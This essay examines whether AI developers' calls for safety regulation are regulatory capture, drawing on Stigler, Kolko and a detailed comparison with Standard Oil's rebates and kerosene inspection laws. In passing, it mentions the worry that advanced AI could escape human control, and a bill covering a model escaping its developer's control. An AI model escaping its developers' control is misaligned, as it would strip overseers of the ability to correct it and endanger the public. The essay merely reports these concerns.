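# Do AI companies that call for safety rules want to shut out rivals? The regulatory capture accusation, the Standard Oil comparison and how to test the claim

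## The accusation and the ideas behind it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, which means they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three ask governments to regulate that work. They say advanced AI could cause great harm or escape human control. Many critics doubt that this is their real reason, or their only one. These critics accuse the companies of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry steers the making or enforcement of regulation away from the public interest and toward its own.

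The accusation is that the leading AI companies are using safety rules to shut out their rivals. Taegan Goddard suggested in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) that the companies may just want regulation "to cement their market position and block new competitors". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists this charge with hype and "doomerism" among the accusations that his company's advocacy has drawn.

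The requests grew more demanding during 2026. In June Anthropic asked for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that the company wanted "to lock in its own dominance". In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

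By the start of December, Amodei (2026) had called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for a federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators stationed inside the companies. The law would also limit how fast developers may use AI to build better AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed a proposal for a global pact on human control of AI, and that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws.

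### The parties

The developers that ask for rules want different ones. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five companies. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a model's release. Google prefers a body that the industry funds and the government supervises. Developers would self-certify to this body before releasing a significantly more capable model. In its 2023 blueprint, Microsoft proposed that a regulator license both the models and the data centres that train them. OpenAI would build up an existing federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and leaves open whether the center could halt a release. Meta rejects any review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could cause the United States to lose its lead.

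Investors in smaller AI companies have also fought safety bills, as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did in California in 2024. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have a particular worry that they may be unable to meet some rules however much they spend, because they cannot supervise a model after release. Meta has released many such models. But Google joined a July 2026 statement in support of open weights, so the camps overlap.

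Many safety researchers outside the companies also want binding rules, but they want the government to write them, not the industry. Critics dispute whether METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, is independent of Anthropic. Antimonopoly groups distrust concentrated corporate power in any form, but several support mandatory safety standards, so people who distrust the big developers do not necessarily oppose regulation. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects to letting Amodei, whose company he thinks is winning the race, hold so much power over its pace.

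The US administration has mostly sided with the accusers. David Sacks, a venture investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, told CBS News that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now run.

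### Intent, effect and outcome

The accusation that AI companies are "using safety rules to shut out their rivals" combines three claims that need separate proof. The claim about intent is that the companies back these rules in order to exclude competitors. The claim about effect is that the rules would exclude competitors, whatever anyone intended. The claim about outcome is that the companies have already captured the government, so that it makes or enforces rules for their benefit at the public's expense.

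Any of these can be true without the others. A company that sincerely expects a catastrophe might support an audit requirement that only a firm with a large compliance department can meet. Another might lobby for years to shut out its rivals and get nothing. A rule can also keep some firms out of a market while serving the public well, as a ban on untested drugs does, so even a proven effect on competition does not prove capture.

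In practice people mix these claims together. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, is one of the fullest statements of the accusation and makes all three. Erickson begins with an outcome from the airline industry, whose old US regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, approved no new trunk carrier in 40 years. He then turns to what Amodei wants, noting that Amodei would like the government to mediate when competitors discuss how fast to move. He also notes that Amodei's September essay does not mention product liability, which Erickson thinks would cost Anthropic more than audits would, and that people who invested in Anthropic also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. On effect, he argues that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and startups cannot.

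These arguments differ a good deal in strength. The one about fixed costs, an example of what economists call raising rivals' costs, doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and anyone can check it against the text of a bill. The result would depend largely on the coverage threshold, the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a rule applies. A threshold that exempts startups spares them the cost that Erickson has in mind. The funding ties are weaker evidence than he suggests. An investor who hoped to profit from a protected market might fund both a developer and a campaign to regulate it, but so might one who feared AI and wanted careful people to build it under supervision. The ties also fit a mixture of the two, the kind of coalition that economists call "bootleggers and Baptists", in which moral advocates and firms that stand to profit support the same rule.

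### Stigler's theory

The best-known academic source for the suspicion that businesses like being regulated is Stigler (1971), *The theory of economic regulation*. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then gets most of the benefit. He was disputing the view that governments regulate to protect the public.

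Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state can sell its power to coerce, and an industry can want four things from it: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new firms, restrictions on substitute products, and fixed prices. Cash is usually not the best choice, because new firms enter the industry to share it. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which he estimated cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. He thought the refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to split it with every new refinery. He therefore hypothesized that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

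Voters had little reason to object, because $5 billion spread over the roughly 200 million Americans of the time comes to about $25 each per year. Few people will study oil policy for $25. They also vote seldom, on all issues at once, and mostly for representatives, so a small loss on one issue hardly affects how they vote. For the refiners the same quota was worth billions, and they could offer a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. Small groups with large stakes therefore organise when large groups with small stakes do not, and nobody has to be corrupt or even unusually cynical for this to happen.

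Stigler also listed ways in which politics reduces what an industry gains from regulation. One is that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, while the largest could import 3.8 percent. This counts against the accusation aimed at Anthropic and OpenAI, which assumes that the biggest firms will prevail over small ones in the legislature.

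For evidence Stigler went to truck weight limits. By the early 1930s every US state restricted the size and weight of trucks, and the railways, which were losing short-haul freight to them, had pushed for restrictions. In Texas and Louisiana their hand was plain to see. A truck that served only one railway station, and so did not compete with the trains, could carry 14,000 pounds. A truck that served two or more stations could carry 7,000. To look for the same influence across the country, Stigler fitted an equation to the states' limits:

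weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm people) + c × (average length of a rail haul) + d × (share of highways with a high-grade surface)

Each term stands for an interest. Farmers owned trucks and wanted to be allowed heavy ones. Railways feared competition from trucks mainly on short routes, so they had less reason to object where rail hauls were long. The public worried about damage to roads, which was less severe where roads were good. If interests shape rules, b, c and d should all be positive. All three were positive and statistically significant.

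That is suggestive, but a government that cared only about the public might have produced much the same numbers. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, report the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's objection that states with long rail hauls may also have few people. Heavy trucks would endanger fewer people there, so a sensible legislature would allow them to be heavier anyway. The station rule in Texas and Louisiana is harder to justify as serving the public, because a truck that stops at one station damages the road as much as a truck that stops at two.

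The truck case also differs from AI because the railways won limits on somebody else's vehicles, while frontier developers are asking for rules that would bind themselves. The closer parallel in Stigler's paper is occupational licensing, where practitioners accept a licence that also keeps newcomers out, but his evidence is weakest for that case. He tested whether states licensed an occupation earlier when it was larger and more concentrated in cities. He called the results "not robust", and more than half of the coefficients were not significant.

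Events after 1971 also cast doubt on the phrase "as a rule". Within a decade or so the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which Carrigan and Coglianese find hard to reconcile with a theory that regulation persists because it protects incumbents. Meanwhile, Congress was passing environmental and safety laws that the affected industries opposed. The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), concludes that the theory fits trucking and licensing but was harder to apply to this newer "social regulation". The blog itself suggests that capture is more likely when a government sets prices and conditions of entry.

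Some of the AI proposals, such as a duty to report incidents or publish a risk assessment, look like social regulation. Others, such as a power to block a model's release, control entry whatever their purpose, and Stigler's warning applies much more strongly to them.

### Capturing an agency and shaping a law

Carrigan and Coglianese point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper. The phrase usually brings to mind an agency that has come to serve the industry it regulates. A standard example is the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States until the government abolished it after the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in April 2010 and killed eleven workers. A federal investigation after the explosion found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from drilling companies and had rubber-stamped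 inspection reports, according to Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture*.

An investigator in a case like that can examine inspections, penalties and the later careers of officials. There is little such evidence in the AI dispute because most of the bodies in question, including Anthropic's agency, Google's self-certification body and Microsoft's licensing authority, are only proposals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does exist, and some states have passed AI laws, but the dispute is mainly about what laws Congress should write.

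Capture can happen at that stage too. Carpenter and his Harvard colleague David Moss define it as something that can affect regulation "in law or application", as quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* Their definition also requires that regulation be diverted from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A rule that happened to suit Anthropic would not qualify unless Anthropic had worked for that result, and one favourable clause would not be enough.

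Anyone alleging capture also has to say what the public interest is. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter admits that this is hard and suggests looking to the statutes Congress has passed. Capture then means steering policy away from a statute's aims and toward the industry's interests. That works for an agency with a founding law, but it gives almost no help when the law itself is in dispute, as with frontier AI. There, a critic has to argue directly that a different rule would have protected the public at least as well with less harm to competition. Carpenter also says that there are no agreed measures or warning signs of capture. Moss and Carpenter describe capture as "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", which leaves room for a law that is partly sound and partly favors the firms that helped draft it.

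The claim about outcome is currently the weakest of the three, at least for the federal government. The companies have repeatedly asked for binding rules. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026) reported in September that the president and Congress were in no hurry to act, and by December they still had not. If these companies had captured the government and wanted to use it against their rivals, they would presumably have gotten something by now. But an industry can also profit from having no rules, so the government could be serving it by not acting. We also can't infer much from the lack of a law so far about the terms of one that Congress might pass later.

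## What Standard Oil did, and how far the comparison holds

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. About a decade later it refined some 90 percent of the oil in the United States, and Americans have compared large companies with it ever since. David Sacks has applied the comparison to Anthropic's safety advocacy. According to Quimby (2026), in *Anthropic at $1T*, he asked listeners of the All-In podcast in May 2026 to imagine that Rockefeller had renamed his company "Safe Oil" and got the public to discuss safety instead of monopoly. The comparison has become known by the phrase "Standard Oil with better PR". Quimby, a technology blogger, presents the phrase once as a statement by Sacks and once as a question, so it may be a paraphrase. In August, Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that he had repeated the underlying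 charge of regulatory capture.

Quimby turns the "Safe Oil" story, which describes something Rockefeller did not do, into a claim about what he did. In his account, Anthropic and Standard Oil both start from a dominant position and use "a regulatory pretext (safety, in Anthropic's case; refining standards, in Rockefeller's)", and the government eventually steps in. This gives the critics a striking precedent if Rockefeller really used refining standards to shut out rivals. Otherwise, the comparison is mostly about size.

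Blakeley (2026), in *The New Standard Oil*, compares AI companies to Standard Oil because they are buying up their own supply chains, from raw materials to power generation, not because they call for safety rules.

### How Standard Oil came to dominate

Standard's main product was kerosene for lamps. The crude oil came from western Pennsylvania, and most of the customers lived far away. The world used about five million barrels in 1871, and more than three and a half million of those went abroad, according to The Observatory's *Cutting to Kill*. That piece reprints a chapter of the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, which ran in McClure's Magazine from 1902 to 1904. Refineries were fairly cheap to build, so freight costs often determined which refiner made money.

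Railroads published their rates but gave big customers rebates, or partial refunds. In 1868 the Lake Shore Railroad gave Rockefeller's firm a steep discount in return for a promise to ship at least 60 carloads of oil a day. Smaller refiners complained that they could never ship enough to qualify.

The South Improvement Company, which a few refiners and three railroads planned in late 1871, went much further. The railroads would raise their published rates and give member refiners a rebate. On crude oil bound for Cleveland, for example, the published rate was to be 80 cents a barrel, and a member would get 40 cents back. The railroads would also pay the company a "drawback" of 40 cents on every barrel an outsider shipped. An outsider would therefore pay twice as much as a member, and half of his money would go to his competitors. The railroads agreed to send the company daily reports of who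 was shipping oil, how much, and to whom.

Pennsylvania's oil producers learned of the plan in February 1872 and refused to sell to anyone involved. The state cancelled the company's charter that spring, before the contracts took effect. In the meantime Standard had bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland, by the usual count.

The economist William Shughart, in the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, thinks historians make too much of a scheme that never went into operation. He says critics have to rely on the threat it posed. But the threat may have been enough to make Cleveland refiners sell. A refiner deciding in March 1872 had to judge by the freight rates he expected, and he had good reason to expect terrible ones.

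The practice continued after the scheme collapsed. In an extract in *On The Standard Oil Company*, Tarbell writes that Rockefeller took rebates on most of his shipments for fifteen years and collected drawbacks on other people's oil for part of that time. Low freight rates also let him limit the output of the refiners who remained. In 1876 the Cleveland firm of Scofield, Shurmer and Teagle could refine 180,000 barrels a year, but agreed to refine only 85,000 if Rockefeller got it the same rebates he received. Tarbell describes this agreement in a chapter that The Observatory reprints as *The Legitimate Greatness of the Standard Oil Company*, in which she also credits the company for its efficiency. She thought that refiners accepted such limits chiefly to get Standard's freight rates, and then found the limits profitable.

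By 1878 Standard Oil controlled about 90 percent of the nation's petroleum, according to American Heritage's *1870s Standard Oil*. It took over the pipelines that were replacing the railroads, and in 1882 Rockefeller put his companies under a single trust. When Congress outlawed such trusts in 1890, Standard reorganised as a holding company and kept operating. Macmillan's history textbook chapter *John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil, and the Trust* puts its share at more than 90 percent in that decade.

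Competition then reduced Standard's share without court intervention. New oil fields in Texas supplied new refiners, including Texaco and Gulf, and Royal Dutch Shell entered the American market after Congress repealed a protective tariff in 1909. By 1911 Standard had less than 70 percent of refining, according to the Cato Institute article. That May the Supreme Court found that the company had unlawfully restrained trade and ordered it to split into 34 companies. The same shareholders owned all of them at first, and by the end of 1913 Rockefeller's fortune had grown from about $300 million to more than $900 million. Shughart and his colleagues tested several explanations for this rise and found support for none.

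### What economists make of it

The economist John McGee went through the record of the 1911 case and found that Standard had mostly bought its rivals at a fair price. His 1958 paper, *Predatory Price Cutting*, rejects the traditional story that Standard cut its prices below cost until its rivals failed, then raised prices again. His argument is partly arithmetic. If a large firm sells 900 barrels, a small one sells 100, and the large firm drives the price a dollar a barrel below cost, the large firm loses $900 and the small one only $100. The small firm can also close until prices recover, or sell its refinery to someone who will reopen it then. Buying the rival at a fair price would usually be cheaper for the large firm.

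A large firm loses less if it cuts its price only in the towns where it has a competitor. Tarbell collected many complaints that Standard did this. An Ohio dealer who had ordered independent oil wrote that Standard had put its own oil in the shop next door at six cents a gallon. A firm in Lockhart, Texas, wrote in 1894 that a man from Standard's local affiliate had offered it a monthly salary to stop selling oil. He had threatened to cut prices below its costs if it refused. When the firm asked whether oil would stay cheap afterwards, he said that the affiliate "would advance the price at once should they succeed in destroying competition" (The Observatory reprints the letter).

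That letter partly supports McGee, since the agent tried to buy the firm out before he threatened it. It also shows a weakness in his case, because a credible threat of a price war makes it cheaper to buy a rival. The economists James Dalton and Louis Esposito reexamined the trial record in 2007 and found a good deal of evidence of predatory pricing that McGee had discounted.

Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein offered a different explanation in *Monopolization by "Raising Rivals' Costs"* (1996). They argued that Standard's power came from enforcing a cartel among the railroads that carried oil. The railroads wanted to stop undercutting one another, and they could agree to divide the traffic. Under the South Improvement plan, the Pennsylvania was to get 45 percent and the Erie and the New York Central 27.5 percent each. But any of them could gain by secretly offering a lower rate. Standard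 shipped enough oil to prevent this by moving its business away from a railroad that was carrying more than its share. In return, on this account, the railroads charged Standard's rivals more, and the rivals sold their businesses.

Shughart regards the rebates as ordinary business. A railroad has to pay for its tracks and terminals however little it carries, so a customer who fills whole trains every day is worth a discount. Standard also built its own tank cars, which carried far more than wooden barrels could, and leased them to the railroads. All of this could justify a lower rate on Standard's own oil, but not the drawbacks, which the railroads paid Standard on oil it had neither loaded nor shipped. Granitz and Klein can explain those payments as Standard's share of the cartel's profits.

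In *Who's Afraid of Standard Oil?* (2021), Zorina Khan, an economist at Bowdoin College, points out that kerosene cost 30 cents a gallon when Rockefeller founded Standard Oil and about six cents two decades later, while output grew enormously. A textbook monopolist would have restricted output and raised prices. She also disputes the market share usually attributed to Standard, because most of its sales were overseas, where it faced Russian, British and other competitors. By her figures, it had 14 percent of the world market in 1909.

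The price of kerosene did fall, but it's hard to know how much of the fall was due to Standard. The price had already dropped by more than half between 1865 and 1870, before Standard existed, when Rockefeller's firm was one of many. Crude oil also became very cheap. By 1886 producers had more than 33 million barrels in storage and were selling new oil for about 71 cents a barrel. The important question is whether kerosene would have been even cheaper with more refiners, and we can't tell from Khan's figures.

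Khan and Shughart both say they want to discourage antitrust cases against today's technology companies. Tarbell had interests too, since her father made wooden barrels, a trade that Rockefeller's tank cars damaged, and her brother was treasurer of Pure Oil, a competitor of Standard's. These writers argue over freight rates, purchases, price wars and lower costs, but none of them traces Standard's dominance to a safety law.

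### Exploding lamps and the inspection laws

Kerosene safety laws addressed a real danger. Kerosene comes out of a still after lighter liquids such as gasoline and naphtha. Hardly anyone wanted the lighter liquids before cars, so a refiner could make more money by leaving some in his kerosene. They evaporate easily, and the vapour could collect above the oil in a lamp and explode. Shughart writes that such explosions killed 3,000 people a year and blames impurities in competitors' products. He adds that Rockefeller chose the word "Standard" to tell customers his oil was of consistent quality.

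Inspectors could identify dangerous oil with a simple test. They warmed a sample slowly in a small cup set in a water bath and passed a small flame over the surface every few degrees. The flash point was the temperature at which the vapour first flashed. The fire point, which is somewhat higher, was the temperature at which the oil itself kept burning. Oil containing naphtha flashes at a lower temperature than pure kerosene, so a legal minimum flash point would keep the worst mixtures off the market. The reading depended on the inspector's method, however, since an open cup, for instance, lets vapour escape and gives a higher figure than a closed one.

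In 1867, three years before Standard Oil existed, Congress made it a crime to sell lamp oil with a fire point below 110 degrees Fahrenheit. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *United States v. Dewitt*, holding that trade within a state was the state's responsibility to police. States then passed their own inspection laws, with different minimum temperatures. Many appointed inspectors who tested and branded the barrels and charged a fee for each one.

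Rules like these could have helped Standard even if it had nothing to do with passing them. A company that already makes safer kerosene loses little when the law requires it, while a competitor who has been selling naphtha as lamp oil loses his extra profit. A large refiner would also have found it easier to sell the naphtha separately. But a good safety rule should take business from companies that endanger their customers. The laws also weren't especially hard on small firms as such, because the fee was charged per barrel, so a refiner of 100 barrels paid the same rate as a refiner of 100,000. The audits that Erickson objects to in The Alpena News have a fixed cost, which is a heavier burden on small firms relative to their size.

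Henry Demarest Lloyd, a journalist who attacked the trust in *Wealth Against Commonwealth* (1894), and Tarbell both accused Standard of having a hold over state inspectors. A friendly inspector could enforce the law in Standard's favour in two ways. He might pass its bad oil, which would put customers at risk but leave competitors alone. Or he might fail a competitor's good oil, which would turn a safety law into a way of excluding rivals, and only this resembles what Sacks says Anthropic wants.

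The charges about the inspectors, even if all true, would not show that inspection created the monopoly or that Standard had asked for the inspection laws. Standard reached its 90 percent within about eight years, and Tarbell, a critic of the company, put its alliance with the railroads at the centre of her account. Quimby gives no evidence for his remark that refining standards were Rockefeller's pretext.

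### What Standard wanted from government

In most of the political fights that Tarbell describes, Standard was trying to stop regulation. In *The Standard Oil Company and Politics*, another chapter reprinted by The Observatory, she writes that two congressmen with ties to the company were largely responsible for killing the first bill to regulate interstate commerce, in 1876. Standard also opposed a "free pipe-line" bill that independent oil men had wanted for years. In 1888, she says, it used its influence against any investigation of trusts and any law to restrain them. In her preface, also reprinted there, she writes that the company "has led in the struggle against legislation directed against combinations".

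In 1887 small oil producers campaigned hard for a Pennsylvania bill to limit Standard Oil's pipeline and storage charges, and Standard fought it. By then a Standard company had a monopoly on gathering and carrying crude oil by pipeline. The Billingsley Bill would have cut its charge for gathering oil from 20 cents a barrel to 10 and reduced what it could charge for storage. Standard sent its best lawyer to the state capital, used newspapers it subsidised to argue against the bill, and engaged a young legislator to organise the opposition. The bill failed. Tarbell sympathised with the producers but admitted the bill was dreadfully drafted, with several prices set below the cost of the service.

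In oil, the small firms asked for regulation and Standard Oil resisted it. Critics of the AI companies describe the reverse. A dominant company may have good reasons to seek or oppose regulation, depending on what the law would do, but Standard's resistance is a poor precedent for a company that invites regulation in order to profit from it.

The worst political scandal began in January 1884, when the Ohio legislature elected Henry B. Payne to the Senate. His son was Standard's treasurer, and nobody had mentioned Payne as a candidate during the campaign. People said the company had bought the seat, and some talked of a $65,000 check cashed in Cleveland. The next legislature examined some 55 witnesses and found that the testimony did not prove bribery but deserved the Senate's attention. The Senate voted 44 to 17 not to investigate. In 1887 Payne voted against the Interstate Commerce Bill.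 Tarbell concedes that nobody ever proved the company had given a cent, and she calls the earlier stories about its hold on politicians "more or less poor in evidence". People in the AI dispute also treat a company's silence, or its friends in office, as an admission of guilt, and the Payne case is a useful warning against doing so.

Rockefeller did ask for regulation in one document. In 1899 the US Industrial Commission, which Congress had set up to study trusts among other things, sent him written questions, including one about what laws he would recommend. His first choice was a federal law "under which corporations may be created and regulated, if that be possible". If it was not, he wanted the states to pass uniform laws that encouraged large combinations of capital and allowed supervision "sufficient to prevent frauds upon the public".

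His company's legal troubles suggest why. States had been suing Standard since the early 1880s, beginning with Ohio and later including Texas, Tennessee and Missouri. Shughart cites a count of 33 complaints between 1880 and 1911. A federal charter might have protected the company from many of these governments. Displacing state laws with a federal law on the same subject is now called preemption, and a company today might likewise prefer one regulator in Washington to fifty elsewhere. But Rockefeller's answer didn't concern the safety of kerosene, and he didn't ask for any rule that would have burdened small refiners in particular.

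Congress never passed such a law. In 1903, when it was about to create a Bureau of Corporations with power to investigate large companies, President Theodore Roosevelt told reporters that Rockefeller had sent telegrams urging senators to oppose it, but people around Rockefeller had sent them. Standard Oil did not welcome all federal oversight. It had reason to oppose the bureau, whose 1906 report on the company's freight rates helped prepare the case that broke the company up.

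### Kolko's argument

The historian Gabriel Kolko built a general theory on episodes of this kind. In *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), he argued that big business was behind much of the federal regulation of the early twentieth century, which most people remember as a defeat for big business. In his account, the great mergers around 1900 failed to end competition. New firms kept entering, and the largest companies kept losing market share, as Standard did to Texaco and Gulf. Business leaders could not stabilise their industries privately, so they turned to the federal government. Kolko called the result "political capitalism".

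Kolko's argument overlaps with Stigler's, though Kolko belonged to the New Left and Stigler was a free-market economist. It is also closer to what critics say about AI companies than anything in Standard Oil's own history. His best example is probably meat inspection. He argued that the large Chicago packers supported federal inspection in 1906 because a government stamp would reassure foreign buyers and because inspection would reach smaller competitors who had escaped it. The packers still objected to paying for the inspectors and to putting dates on their cans, and Congress gave way on both points.

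Other historians have objected that Kolko took businessmen's approval of a law as evidence that they had caused it. A company that expects some law to pass has reason to support a mild version, and its letters will then look much like those of a company that wanted a law all along. Railroads and the merchants who paid their rates also wanted opposite things, so almost any railroad law would have pleased some business interest. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) challenged Kolko on the results of regulation. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Kolko had portrayed as serving the railroads, refused them rate increases in the years before the First World War, and Martin blamed the commission for depriving them of investment.

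These objections don't rule out a weaker thesis, that large firms sometimes support regulation and usually try to shape it. Meat inspection fits that thesis well, though people who bought canned beef also had an interest in what was in it.

### Comparing oil with AI

The comparison with Anthropic is weakest on market share, because Anthropic faces strong competitors of a kind Rockefeller did not have in 1880. Quimby bases the comparison on growth and expectations. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026, and private share sales implied a value of about $1 trillion for the company. But he also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on a set of hard hacking tasks, against 68.6 percent for an Anthropic model that the company had not released to the public. An open-weight model from Alibaba that could run on a laptop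 tied with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a test of computer work. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was selling access to a model at about a sixth of Anthropic's price.

This depends partly on how one defines the market, as it did with oil. Standard had 90 percent of American refining at its height, but only 14 percent of the world market in 1909, by Khan's figures. A critic could likewise count only the most capable models, where a few companies lead, and leave out the cheaper ones that many businesses find good enough. The accusation would then be that several companies dominate the market jointly, and the South Improvement Company, which brought a group of refiners together with three railroads, would be a better comparison than Standard at its height.

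Standard also had power over transport, which every oil seller needed. Rockefeller first got favourable treatment from the railroads and later controlled the pipelines. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, and Anthropic has had to rent much of that from others. In May 2026 it took over the entire capacity of a Memphis data centre, more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from SpaceX, which has its own AI business. Here Anthropic looks more like an oil producer who had to use Standard's pipelines. The comparison fits Google better, because it designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. A developer could still sign long contracts for so much capacity that newcomers could not get any. Antitrust authorities would have reason to investigate that, but it has nothing to do with safety rules.

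The hazards differ mainly in how well people understand them. Exploding lamps killed people every year, chemists knew why, and an inspector with a cup and a thermometer could tell safe oil from dangerous oil in a few minutes. The catastrophes that Anthropic and OpenAI warn about have not happened, and nobody has a test for them that works as well as the flash test. The danger may still be real, but an AI regulator would have to rely more on judgment than an oil inspector did, and so would have more room to favour one company over another.

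The laws also work differently. A kerosene law set a numerical standard that every barrel had to meet, but nobody needed the inspector's permission to open a refinery. The bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October 2026 would let the government stop a model's release or use, but only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to a Politico report quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A small company whose models posed none of these risks would have little to fear from that power, though the cost of showing that its models were safe in these ways might be a bigger concern if the law required it to.

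The evidence of intent is much fuller against Standard than against Anthropic. Tarbell obtained papers showing that people in railroad offices regularly told Standard about its competitors' shipments. One agent was told by telegram to offer a dealer a rebate of three-quarters of a cent a gallon if he could stop a competitor's car of oil. In the Lockhart letter, an agent explained that prices would go up once the competition was gone. These documents show an intention to exclude rivals by commercial means. The case against Anthropic's motives depends more on hearsay and on inference from what the company stands to gain. Fortune reports one critic's claim that people he trusts told him Amodei had said that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". The remark would be striking if he made it, but it would show what he expected of the technology, not why he supports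 audits.

The outcomes are hard to compare because Congress has not passed the law that the AI companies want. Standard Oil lost market share to competitors and was then broken up under an antitrust law aimed at monopoly, not unsafe oil.

Safety law did not make Standard Oil a monopoly. Economists disagree about what did, but none of their explanations is safety law. It is more plausible that Standard, once dominant, exploited safety law through friendly inspectors, as Lloyd and Tarbell charged. That would be a good reason to care who inspects AI models and who pays the inspectors, but it would tell us little about why a company asks for inspection. Standard's record does support being suspicious of a dominant company that talks about the public good, whether the company favors regulation or opposes it.

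AT&T is a better precedent for what Sacks describes. Third Bit's *Big Tech is Like Standard Oil* (2026) recounts how, from the 1910s until its breakup in 1984, the telephone company accepted regulation of its rates in exchange for a monopoly protected from rivals. The terms of that deal were explicit and concerned prices and the right to serve a market. The proposals from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI concern the testing and release of models, so a critic would have to show that the costs they impose would keep rivals out.

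## The case that safety rules protect the leading companies

Critics began to argue that safety rules would shut out smaller AI companies as soon as a leading developer asked for strong rules. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). In the U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Richard Durbin marvels at large companies that "plead with us to regulate them" and sums up their message as "stop me before I innovate again".

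### From licences to a "DMV for AI"

People outside the hearing room were quicker to see a commercial motive. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told the Washington Examiner (2023) that startups might not have the "time or cash" to deal with a new agency. He thought licences would also hold back open-source developers, who were catching up with Google and OpenAI. Econlib, an economics website, argued that OpenAI could protect its profits by constantly improving ChatGPT or, more easily, by getting the government to limit the number of competitors.

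In business slang, a "moat" is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. In a leaked memo earlier that month, a Google researcher had warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had one. Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* connected the memo to the testimony. Also at the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked who would be qualified to run the new system, and Altman offered to send recommendations. On WNYC Studios' *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, the journalist Will Oremus wondered whether it still counts as capture if lawmakers "just hand you the keys to the regulations".

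Altman said he did not want to slow down startups or open source, but added, "We still need them to comply with things", as The Verge reported. He later clarified that rules should apply only "above a capability threshold", according to DP Tribune. By May 2025 he was telling the Senate that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval of models in advance, a reversal that Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) describes. If he had wanted licences to keep out rivals, he would have had more reason to support them then than in 2023, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its R1 model that January and OpenAI faced more cheap competition.

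Three weeks after the 2023 hearing, the venture investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which gave the accusation much of its vocabulary. He divided the people calling for AI rules into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the supporters and the profiteers of alcohol prohibition. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI could cause a disaster, while his Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from startups and open source. He thought the Bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he proposed letting big companies and startups alike build AI as fast as they can, without letting the big ones achieve regulatory capture.

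In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay shared by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who described himself in it as "deeply afraid" of where AI was going (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

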